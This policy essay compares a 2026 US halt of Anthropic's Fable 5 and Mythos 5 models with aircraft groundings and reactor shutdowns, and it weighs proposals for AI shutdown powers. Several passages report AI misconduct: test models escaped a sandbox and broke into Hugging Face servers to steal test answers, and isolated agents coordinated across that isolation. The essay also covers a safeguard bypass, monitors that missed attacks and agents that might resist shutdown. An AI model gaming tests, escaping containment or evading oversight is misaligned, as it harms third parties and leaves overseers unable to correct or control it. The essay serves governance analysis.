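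Some people suspected that the government wanted to punish Anthropic. In February 2026 President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company refused Pentagon contract terms allowing any lawful use. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation Anthropic challenged in court. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, wrote on X that he could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Stamos also thought either was possible, and the secrecy made it impossible to rule out an attack on the company.

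Other critics blamed Anthropic. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed "ridiculous fear mongering" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Two days before the directive, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, agreed that Anthropic had invited controls but considered the order a significant escalation.

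Anthropic's warnings may well explain why officials reacted so strongly to the Amazon report, but they don't establish whether the bypass was dangerous. Anthropic's objection to this order didn't contradict its earlier calls for regulation. It had asked for a statutory process based on technical facts, and it said it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases.

Governments abroad had a different complaint, that the United States had made Anthropic cut its allies off from AI they relied on. Some had already been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. A week before the directive, the president had instructed American security agencies in a memorandum to make sure that no supplier could cut them off in the same way. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight".

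Stamos compared the order unfavourably with an FAA grounding, after which, he said, Boeing knows why its aircraft is on the ground and exactly what would get it flying again. He is right about the reason for the halt, since Boeing knew from the start what worried the FAA, whereas Anthropic had to work out from conversations what it had supposedly done wrong. But the FAA's 2019 order set no conditions for the MAX's return.

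### The return of the models and the terms

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the less restricted of the two models, to selected American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Disruption was limited because Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few companies had built anything essential on it. Stamos thought withdrawing the older Opus 4.8 would have brought down company systems around the world, because most businesses had not prepared a substitute model or tested their software with one. Even so, Greenberg Traurig told clients to look for internal tools that might call the two models without anyone noticing, for example because the software automatically switched to the newest version.

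Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupts harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's experts had few objections to the model as it was on 12 June, and the new classifier was probably not the main reason the halt ended.

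Lutnick described the terms publicly. As quoted by Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Anthropic agreed to:

- look for security risks in the models and deal with them
- work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models
- tell the government about malicious activity.

According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick also wrote that the two weeks of talks were about ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a far broader concern than the flaw Amazon had found.

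In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry. The company said it was already doing some of this work. Neither side's public account mentions a penalty for breaking the commitments or an end date.

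Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls the result "an ad hoc licensing regime". He argues that companies can legally release models but in practice must meet standards that officials devise in secret. A single halt is weak evidence of a regime, but the second of Lutnick's terms covers future releases, so any company that read it had reason to consult the government before its next launch.

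To make such decisions more predictable, Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate the severity of a bypass. The scale considers how much the bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. Such a scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about in June, but companies that write their own scale have an interest in setting the threshold high.

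### The break-in at Hugging Face

Three weeks after the controls ended, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious failure, which no government had ordered anything to prevent. The company had been testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype, could attack computer systems. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse and switched off the filters it uses for customers.

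The test environment had no direct connection to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software at its boundary, escaped through it, and inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test. They broke into its servers and took the answers from a live database. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were fixated on passing the test and went to extreme lengths to do so.

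The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, inside OpenAI's own systems. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their models had also broken into outside systems during testing.

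Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own network. OpenAI then deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI acted voluntarily, as UPS did when it parked its MD-11s in November 2025 before the FAA grounded them, but in OpenAI's case no regulator then ordered a halt.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has the clearest existing power to halt a frontier model. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

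The Commission can demand measures that reduce a risk only after it evaluates the model and finds a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm across the EU. For a recall, the Act requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. The Commission therefore has more freedom to demand a recall, the harshest measure, than to demand that a risk be reduced, though a court would probably expect strong evidence for a recall.

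The Commission can also open a structured dialogue before it requests anything, and can turn a company's promises into binding commitments. Anthropic's promises to Lutnick have not been published in any such binding form. But Article 93 has no emergency procedure like the FAA's, so it suits a dispute lasting months better than one lasting a weekend. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission might struggle to use it against an unreleased prototype like the OpenAI one that posed the danger in July.

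### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to give the US government explicit power to shut down AI systems. Lieu also cited Fable and Mythos, complaining that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly" use an export law (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

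Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of four things had happened outside testing:

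- the system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage
- it hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it escaped control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires actual harm. The fourth is very broad because AI agents often misunderstand what people want, so the bill's requirement that any order be proportionate would matter a great deal.

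A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. These time limits match those for challenging an FAA emergency order before the NTSB, but the Secretary would be reviewing the Secretary's own decision. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no conditions for ending a shutdown, so a company could face the same uncertainty as Anthropic did in June.

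Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. If a model earns more than about $7.3 billion a year, its daily revenue exceeds the larger fine, so its developer could in theory lose less by paying than by stopping. The government could also ask a court to intervene.

The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The sources differ on whether that revenue must come from AI generally (Nusca, *An ‘AI Kill Switch Act,’ engaged*, 2026) or from the system itself (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). On the second reading, a model could not be subject to an order in its launch year, because it would have earned nothing the year before.

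It is also unclear whether the bill would have applied to either event Lieu cited. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards, but none of the four triggers had occurred. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a structured test, which the bill excludes. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the models got out, since the bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place "in a controlled environment". But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define. The gap probably wasn't deliberate, because a draft dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, has the same exclusion.

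The bill also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Lieu acknowledged in August that these were a difficult problem, because the developer cannot repair or withdraw copies that others have already downloaded.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to chair their caucus from January, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

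## Visible failures and hidden hazards as grounds for a halt

California suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The US government restricted Fable 5 because researchers had got past its safeguards, although nobody had reported any harm. Cruise's crash was a visible failure, while the gap in Fable's safeguards was a latent hazard. Most of the earlier halts also fit clearly into one of these two groups. The shutdowns after Fukushima are harder to place because the failure was visible but had not happened at the reactors that were shut down.

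In this table, the clock starts at the event or report that led to the halt:

| Case | Trigger | Time to halt | Evidence in hand | Who pressed for it | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babcock and Wilcox reactors, 1979 | Visible: Three Mile Island accident | 4–7 weeks | Accident sequence, similar design | Union of Concerned Scientists, NRC staff | Up to about 2 months | Agreed changes |
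| Three Mile Island 1, 1979 | Visible: accident at Unit 2 | Already shut; order after 14 weeks | Doubts about plant and owner | NRC commissioners | 6 years | Commissioners' vote, then court rulings |
| DC-10, 1979 | Visible: crash | 12 days | Cracks, two in inspected aircraft | Passengers' association, a judge | 37 days | Inspections, new stall warning |
| Oldest German reactors, 2011 | Visible: accident in Japan | 4–7 days | No new defect | Federal and state leaders | Permanent | Never ended |
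| Hamaoka, 2011 | Visible accident elsewhere, latent earthquake risk | 9 weeks | Official earthquake forecast | Prime minister | Over 15 years | Still shut |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Visible: two crashes | 135 days from the first, 3 from the second | Similar flight paths, wreckage | Foreign regulators, senators | 20 months | Redesign and training |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Visible: data leak | 10 days | Leak, no legal basis shown | Data protection authority | 4 weeks | Privacy changes |
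| Cruise, 2023 | Visible: pedestrian dragged | 22 days | Crash, disputed account of it | California DMV | Over a year | Owner stopped funding it |
| Pipe-stress orders, 1979 | Latent: calculation error | 5 days | Wrong method, some pipes over limits | NRC staff | 72–162 days | Reanalysis and repairs |
| Peach Bottom, 1987 | Latent: sleeping operators | 7 days | Witness reports | NRC staff | 26–32 months | New management and plan |
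| Millstone, 1995–96 | Latent: plant did not match its design | 16 weeks to first restart condition | Engineer's petition, inspections | George Galatis | 27–39 months; Unit 1 for good | Repairs, outside checks |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Latent: probable cracks | 28 weeks | Cracks at six similar reactors | NRC staff | 25 months | New reactor head and managers |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Latent: safeguard bypass | 3 days at most | One report of a bypass | Amazon, US officials | 18 days | New safeguard, agreed terms |

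Some halts over latent hazards came as quickly as those over crashes, but the delay in these cases is measured from a late starting point. The NRC received the first report about the pipe stresses 19 weeks before it understood the error, and one of its inspectors had seen an operator apparently asleep at Peach Bottom 21 months before the order. The table also covers only machines that stopped, not hazards that regulators knew about and tolerated, so it can't show how often regulators act on a warning.

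### What a crash proves

An accident proves that a particular failure can happen, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the failure will recur or which other machines share it.

The day after the Three Mile Island accident, a man in State College, Pennsylvania, asked for the suspension or revocation of reactor licences across the country. His petition appears in the NRC's *Suspension of All Operating Licenses (Generic Letter 79-64)* (1979). The licences depended on owners' analyses showing that the fuel would survive a break in the largest coolant pipe. He argued that all these analyses were invalid because a smaller fault had just melted fuel. But the operators had cut back the emergency pumps, so the accident discredited assumptions about operators more than the calculations about pipes. Its other causes applied most clearly to reactors of the same make.

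Estimating how often a failure will recur requires counting flights as well as crashes. From 2014 to 2018, the world's airlines averaged 8.2 fatal accidents a year on 40.5 million flights, or about 0.2 per million flights, according to the *Fact Sheet Safety* from IATA, the airlines' trade association. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2021) gives the 737 MAX a rate of 7.12 fatal losses per million flights. The MAX had two crashes, so that rate implies about 281,000 flights. At the airlines' average rate, that many flights would produce 0.057 crashes.

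If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the Poisson formula gives the chance of each outcome:

- **No crash:** e^(−m) ≈ 94.5%
- **Exactly one:** m × e^(−m) ≈ 5.4%
- **Two or more:** the remaining 0.16%, or about 1 in 640

The result depends on the number of flights. The Seattle television station KING 5 put it at 650,000, which would raise the chance of two or more crashes to about 1 in 125. With either figure, the crashes alone were a good reason to suspect the aircraft on 10 March 2019, before anyone knew what had caused the crash in Ethiopia.

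In *Boeing 737MAX Thru DC6 Fleet Grounding Decisions Revisited*, Smith, a reliability engineer, proposes using this kind of calculation to ground fleets automatically. An aircraft type would be grounded when a crash came so early that an average type would have less than a 2.5 per cent chance of it, unless strong evidence pointed the other way. The first MAX crash came after 135,980 flights, for which the calculated chance is 2.2 per cent, so the test would have grounded the fleet in October 2018. The test makes the right first decision in five of the six groundings Smith examined. By the same standard, the FAA and its predecessors were right once in five.

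That comparison makes the test look better than it is, because Smith looked only at aircraft that regulators eventually grounded. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2019) counts 51 fatal jet accidents between 2009 and 2018. If every type had been equally safe, about one in 40 of those accidents would still have made a type fail the test by chance, causing roughly one needless grounding in the decade. That might be acceptable. But the DC-10 calculation counts only aircraft whose mechanics had used the forklift method, which the FAA learned about after the crash. The test therefore relied on some knowledge of the cause, which it isn't supposed to need.

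Smith also treats the figure for two crashes, about 1 in 1,000 on slightly different inputs, as the chance that a grounding would be a mistake, but it is the chance that an average aircraft would crash twice so soon. The chance of a mistake also depends on how common bad designs are. Suppose that 1 in 100 new designs had a flaw that gave it the MAX's crash rate. The chance that the MAX was one of them would have risen to about 12 per cent after the first crash and 64 per cent after the second.

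After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew which sensor and software had failed, which was much better evidence than the number of crashes. The number of crashes is more useful for judging the FAA's three-day wait in March 2019. Smith estimates that if the whole fleet had kept flying, there would have been a 4.75 per cent chance of a third crash in that time, or about eight expected deaths. The real risk was lower because much of the world had stopped flying the MAX by the second day.

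### Why latent hazards are easier to dispute

Evidence of a hidden hazard comes from a model, a test or an inspection, and a company can dispute any of these. People argue about a model's inputs and what its result means. In 2004, the GAO and the NRC still disagreed about whether the estimated risk at Davis-Besse had met the NRC's guidelines.

People can argue about whether a test's conditions were realistic, as they did over the MAX's simulated computer fault, or whether its result was unusual, as Anthropic did over Amazon's report. Inspection results are harder to dispute, but inspectors find only what they look for. According to the GAO, the NRC inspected Davis-Besse less and asked fewer questions because it considered the plant's owner a good performer.

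Regulators also find it harder to prove that a halt over a hidden hazard was worthwhile. After a visible failure, later experience can show whether the repairs worked. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) puts the 737 MAX's rate at 0.27 fatal losses per million flights by the end of 2025. That implies about seven million flights without a fatal loss since its return. At the rate before the grounding, there would have been about 50 fatal losses.

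Nobody can make that comparison for the pipe-stress orders. No severe earthquake struck the five plants during the halt, and the repaired pipes were never tested by one. The NRC therefore can't identify an accident that the orders prevented, although critics can calculate the cost of replacement power.

### Do regulators act only after deaths?

The earlier groundings of the DC-10 and the MAX support the claim that regulators wait for people to die. The 2024 grounding of some 737-9s does not, because the door plug accident killed nobody. The claim also fits American reactors badly, since none of the shutdowns in the table followed a death. The pipe-stress orders are the clearest evidence against it, because nothing had broken.

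Davis-Besse is better evidence for the claim. The NRC had strong reasons to expect cracks there but accepted a later shutdown date than its staff had wanted. One difference is that in 1979 the NRC could point to a requirement that the plants had not shown they met. Denton's orders cite General Design Criterion 2, which requires important safety systems to withstand earthquakes. The old calculations could not show that the pipes complied, so he could order a shutdown without first estimating the chance of an earthquake.

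The draft order for Davis-Besse also required the owner to demonstrate reasonable assurance about the reactor head. Travers (2001), in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*, told the commissioners that the staff would wait at least five working days before issuing the order. During that wait the NRC began negotiating with the owner, and its staff ended up judging the chance of an accident before February instead of requiring the owner to demonstrate that assurance.

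A clear rule is only part of the explanation. In 1983 the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down within 30 days for inspection because at least 11 others had cracked pipes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*. As at Davis-Besse, the NRC inferred the danger from cracks at other plants. But the operators of the five reactors had rejected repeated requests to shut down voluntarily, according to an anonymous source cited in NZPA's *N-reactors must close*. That left the NRC little choice but to order the shutdowns. The owner of Davis-Besse offered a compromise, which the NRC (2003) later argued had made an order unnecessary.

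### Weighing the harm against the cost

A simple rule is to halt when the expected harm a pause avoids is greater than the cost of the pause:

**Harm avoided per month = chance that the hazard is real × monthly chance of disaster if it is × loss from the disaster**

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a hazard is real. If it is real, there is a 2 per cent chance each month of a disaster costing $50 billion. The expected harm avoided by a pause is 0.10 × 0.02 × $50 billion, or $100 million a month, so a pause is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

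Regulators should redo the calculation as they learn more. If tests cut the chance that the hazard is real from 10 to 1 per cent, the benefit of a pause falls to $10 million a month, and a pause that was sensible at first may no longer be worth its cost. The Commerce Department seems to have made a similar judgment in June 2026. It withdrew the controls after evaluating "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to the notice quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means controlled technology reaching people who should not have it.

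By this rule, the pipe-stress orders seem hard to justify. Replacement power cost an average of $320,000 a day for each of the four reactors with estimates, or about $117 million a year per reactor. The NRC's highest estimate for an earthquake exceeding a plant's design limit was a 1 in 1,000 chance per year at each site. At that chance, the halt was worth its cost only if such an earthquake would have caused an average of more than $117 billion in damage through the faulty pipes. Average damage that high seems unlikely, since many such earthquakes would not have caused a meltdown, which supports Devanney's view that the plants should have kept running. But if the true chance was ten times as high, which the NRC thought possible, the threshold falls to about $12 billion. Weaker earthquakes that could also break pipes would lower it further.

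Davis-Besse illustrates a worse problem with unknown probabilities, because the NRC's risk estimate left out the hole in the reactor head. The NRC put the added risk of core damage from delaying the shutdown by seven weeks at 1 in 200,000. Even if core damage always cost $300 billion, the expected harm was only $1.5 million. Idling the reactor for those seven weeks would have cost at least $12 million by the NRC's estimates from the 1990s, so the rule would have favoured the delay. Requiring the owner to demonstrate safety gives some protection against hazards that nobody has thought to include in the estimate.

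Another objection is that the rule treats all losses as if money could make up for them. Because a regulator can lift a mistaken pause but cannot undo a disaster, a short halt is justified even when the calculation comes out somewhat against it, provided that useful evidence will arrive soon. The argument weakens if months pass without new evidence. Halts can also become permanent, as they did for the oldest German reactors and for Cruise's driverless cars in California.

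A decision to halt should also account for the harm the halt itself can cause. People died from the coal smoke and high electricity prices that followed the nuclear shutdowns, and security teams might have prevented some attacks with Fable. These losses are easy to overlook because the victims seldom know that a halt affected them.

### Incidents, tests and forecasts in AI

The evidence for halting an AI system can also be a visible failure, such as an incident, or a hidden hazard. The break-in at Hugging Face proved more convincingly than a test score could have that models under test could escape and attack another company. But one incident cannot show how common such failures are. The MAX calculation used a count of flights and a normal accident rate, and Boeing has published accident statistics every year since 1969. AI has no comparable record of uses and failures.

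Regulators also need companies to tell them about incidents. Anthropic has promised to report serious bypasses and misuse, but that promise covers users' actions more clearly than actions a model takes by itself, such as those OpenAI's models took at Hugging Face.

An evaluation result, such as a model's score at finding software flaws, is evidence of a hidden hazard. It shows what the model can do under test conditions, but the danger also depends on who can use the model and what they could already do with other tools.

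A failed safeguard resembles a cracked aircraft part, because the failure is visible but the accident it was meant to prevent has not happened. Before Fable's release, government and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards and found no universal bypass, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Amazon's researchers still found a narrow bypass within days. Anthropic's draft scale would help rank such findings. For the most severe, the company promises to start "deploying preliminary mitigations" immediately, but it does not specify a level at which it would withdraw a model.

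Forecasts of dangerous capability are the easiest to dispute, because they concern abilities that a model may not have yet. AI forecasters have only a few years of data on rapidly changing models, whereas the seismologists who warned about Hamaoka had a long record of earthquakes. A forecast is therefore a better reason to limit a model's release than to stop a system in use, since limiting a release is less disruptive before people depend on the model. DW reported that OpenAI received a request in mid-2026 to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

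Governments could also decide in advance how much risk is too much. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) define a risk threshold as the level above which somebody must act. They cite the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. They argue that no such threshold exists for AI and that AI companies have filled the gap with their own standards. They want elected governments to set the limits and military AI to meet the standards that already apply to other critical systems.

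That approach suits AI with a defined job, such as helping to control a weapon, because engineers can list the ways it might fail. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model like Fable, since nobody can reliably estimate how many deaths the model might cause in a year. A government would also have to decide whether the developer must show that the risk is below the limit or officials must show that it is above.

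## What carries over to AI and what does not

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers show their systems are safe enough, as the makers of reactors and aircraft must to get a licence. A regulator would choose the risk categories and set a limit for each, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI-enabled biological weapons cause a major security crisis. Developers would also need emergency plans, which might let a government halt a dangerous experiment or have a company withdraw a model.

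Reactor designers already work to such a limit, since they must show that core damage would occur less than once in 10,000 years. They can base that estimate on long experience with pumps and valves, but the estimate for Davis-Besse still left out the hole in the reactor head. AI developers have no such experience. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed the same burden of proof for large training runs in *Taking control* (2023), but conceded that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". Requiring proof would therefore amount, for now, to a ban on the largest systems.

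Under Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's 2023 proposal for coordinated pausing, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses the related work and tells its rivals, who pause similar work too. They resume once adequate safeguards are in place.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, examines technologies that people delayed or abandoned, including radiological weapons and nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas argues that we underestimate how often this happens, because technologies that were never built get little attention. But restraint was easier when development was long and unprofitable, when one institution controlled the technology, or when the public disliked it. Maas thinks these conditions are weak or absent for AI.

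Sceptics object to the nuclear comparison because AI is software with thousands of uses, private companies develop it quickly, and experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that make the comparison and found that it can help even where it fails, by showing that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Many of these works concern weapons and treaties. A newer group, which Hatz calls "quite optimistic", treats the NRC and FAA as models for an AI regulator.

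*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) deals most directly with halts. Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and other AI governance documents and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. None fully explained when operation could resume. He also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported AI incidents. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. In deepfake and fraud cases, somebody could often have intervened but lacked clear authority, while in vehicle and robot cases the technical means were mostly missing. The incidents come from a database of reported harms, which probably misses many systems that somebody stopped in time.

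### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

When one aircraft has a defect, the FAA can ground the whole type because others of the same design probably share it. That reasoning is even stronger for copies of an AI model, which are identical, whereas only nine DC-10s had fractured flanges. But customers can fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes), which may remove a fault or add one. Safeguards can also differ between versions. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on the same model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's revealed little about Mythos.

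It is harder to know whether a rival's model has the same fault. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. Perez recounts that a federal judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, companies would need to avoid assuming that a fault in one model is present in the others.

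The NRC's Bulletin 79-07, which asked every reactor owner about the pipe-stress error, is a better precedent. AI companies could answer such a question quickly by running the same test on their own models. Anthropic tested several companies' models in under three weeks after the Fable order.

A halt can reach every user of a hosted model within hours, as it did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) adds that attackers can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so officials may set a prohibitively high bar for releasing downloadable models. A regulator's only good opportunity to intervene with these models comes before release, so a power modelled on aircraft groundings would come too late.

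A parked aircraft is also harmless, while an AI agent stopped halfway through a job may leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions that other systems carry out. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the leak it was meant to prevent. An agent might also resist being stopped. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and 700 joined the attack. They were not resisting a shutdown order, but agents that can get around isolation may also be able to get around a shutdown order.

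Aviation and nuclear regulators could also find that a machine failed to meet written requirements. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) suggests borrowing aviation's detailed documentation and outside checks, such as those in DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software. But engineers following DO-178C trace code back to written requirements, and nobody can do that for the billions of numbers a model learns in training.

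AI companies' own safety policies are the nearest substitute, but they contain little about models already in use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Meta 50 per cent for its policy on pausing development, which sets out detailed steps for a pause but does not cover withdrawing a released model. Perez found that no frontier developer's policy provides for halting a model already running.

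In aviation, the NTSB can criticise the FAA's decisions because it did not make them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI investigated its own agents, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a brief independent investigation. Neither group has the NTSB's legal power to demand evidence. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to add independent investigators to the EU's AI rules and to separate incident reporting from liability.

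Separating the two would make companies less afraid to report problems. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that executives who find a dangerous capability will hesitate to tell a government that might ban the model. But the protection should not cover false reports, or a company like FirstEnergy could mislead its regulator and escape punishment.

When regulators grounded the DC-10 and the MAX, airlines could use other certified aircraft, but users of a halted AI model may turn to something less safe. Froman writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that people outside the United States must now choose between American models they could lose at any time and domestic or open models, largely Chinese, which are less advanced and carry additional risks. Germany had a similar problem when coal replaced much of its lost nuclear power. Before halting a model, a regulator should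 therefore find out what its users would switch to.

The nearest precedents for a halt to AI training are the licensing pause after Three Mile Island and the FAA's cap on MAX production, which both held back machines that were not yet in service. A grounding is not a close match because it stops aircraft already in service. But an AI model can cause harm before it is released, unlike a reactor, which cannot melt down before it is fueled. OpenAI's unreleased prototype attacked another company during a test.

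Proposals to halt AI training tend to borrow from arms control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above an agreed size by controlling chips and data centres. The proposal draws partly on nuclear non-proliferation, which is a better model than reactor licensing because governments would have to detect hidden projects in other countries.

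AI companies have shown some interest in slowing development together. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies and coordinating checks on new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez points out that the proposal leaves open how to stop a system already in use.

### The Airbus A320 software recall of 2025

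The closest aviation case to withdrawing an AI model and restoring an older one began in October 2025, when a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly lost altitude. The crew diverted to Tampa, and Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025) puts the number of reported injuries at 15. Investigators concluded that intense solar radiation might have corrupted data in a flight-control computer. The FAA's testers had simulated a similar fault on the MAX in 2019. The JetBlue drop was brief, but in the worst case the fault could have moved the aircraft's elevators, which control its pitch, enough to overstress the structure.

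On 28 November Airbus (2025) asked airlines to take immediate precautions and said that EASA would make them compulsory. EASA issued an emergency airworthiness directive the same day. *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (Reuters, 2025) cites industry sources who put the recall at some 6,000 jets, more than half the global fleet. *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (ch-aviation) reports that aircraft without the fix before their first flight on 30 November would be grounded.

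Most of the aircraft only had to go back to the previous software version, which took a few hours each. Others needed new hardware. The work was nearly finished within days, according to The Nation Thailand's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare*.

The much smaller MAX fleet was grounded for far longer because Boeing had to redesign MCAS, while Airbus already had an earlier software version without the fault. But the A320 recall was slower than it looks, because at least four weeks passed between the JetBlue flight and the order to airlines.

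### Falling back to an older model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends that AI companies prepare for this kind of reversal. A company could block certain users, limit how often people use a model, remove some of its abilities or withdraw it altogether. It would arrange substitutes in advance for customers who depend on the model for safety. In one hypothetical case, a company withdraws a model worldwide and moves those customers to less capable systems or human operators.

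*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets a stricter rule. Nobody should deploy a model unless it can be safely rolled back or shut down in an emergency at any time. If an organisation comes to depend on a model so much that this is no longer possible, the model must stop actions that affect safety until its operator can shut it down or roll it back again. This would keep a hospital or power company from gradually becoming unable to operate without one model, but it could be expensive, because the organisation would have to keep a second system working and train staff to use it.

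Fable 5 already had a limited fallback. According to Perez, its classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. But switching to one of Anthropic's older models would not have removed the danger if that model could also do what worried officials about Fable, as the company's tests suggest. Reverting the A320's software worked because the newer version had introduced the weakness. An older AI model may have the same weakness as the newer one, and poorer safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues allow for this by having companies also withdraw earlier versions when it is unclear whether reverting would solve the problem.

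Companies have little experience of withdrawing a model that people depend on. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours, Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, and Fable was just as new when it was withdrawn. If a company moved some willing customers to a substitute for an hour as a drill, it would learn which of them could not cope with the switch.

### What AI regulators could copy

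The FAA took days to ground the DC-10 and the MAX. AI agents can do a lot of damage in that time, so the first stop usually has to come from the company running them. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff have had to pause activity that its monitoring flags unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. This reverses the burden of proof that kept Millstone running for years. But the rule only helps if the monitoring detects the problem. When Anthropic tested its own monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, half went undetected in all ten trials.

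**Published triggers.** The NRC had no published triggers for a shutdown order to apply at Davis-Besse. An AI regulator could publish the test results or incidents that would lead to a halt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest making some triggers automatic, for failures that happen too fast for people to discuss, and leaving others to human judgment. But a fixed list would soon be out of date, and companies might train their models to pass the listed tests, so a regulator would still need a general emergency power like the FAA's.

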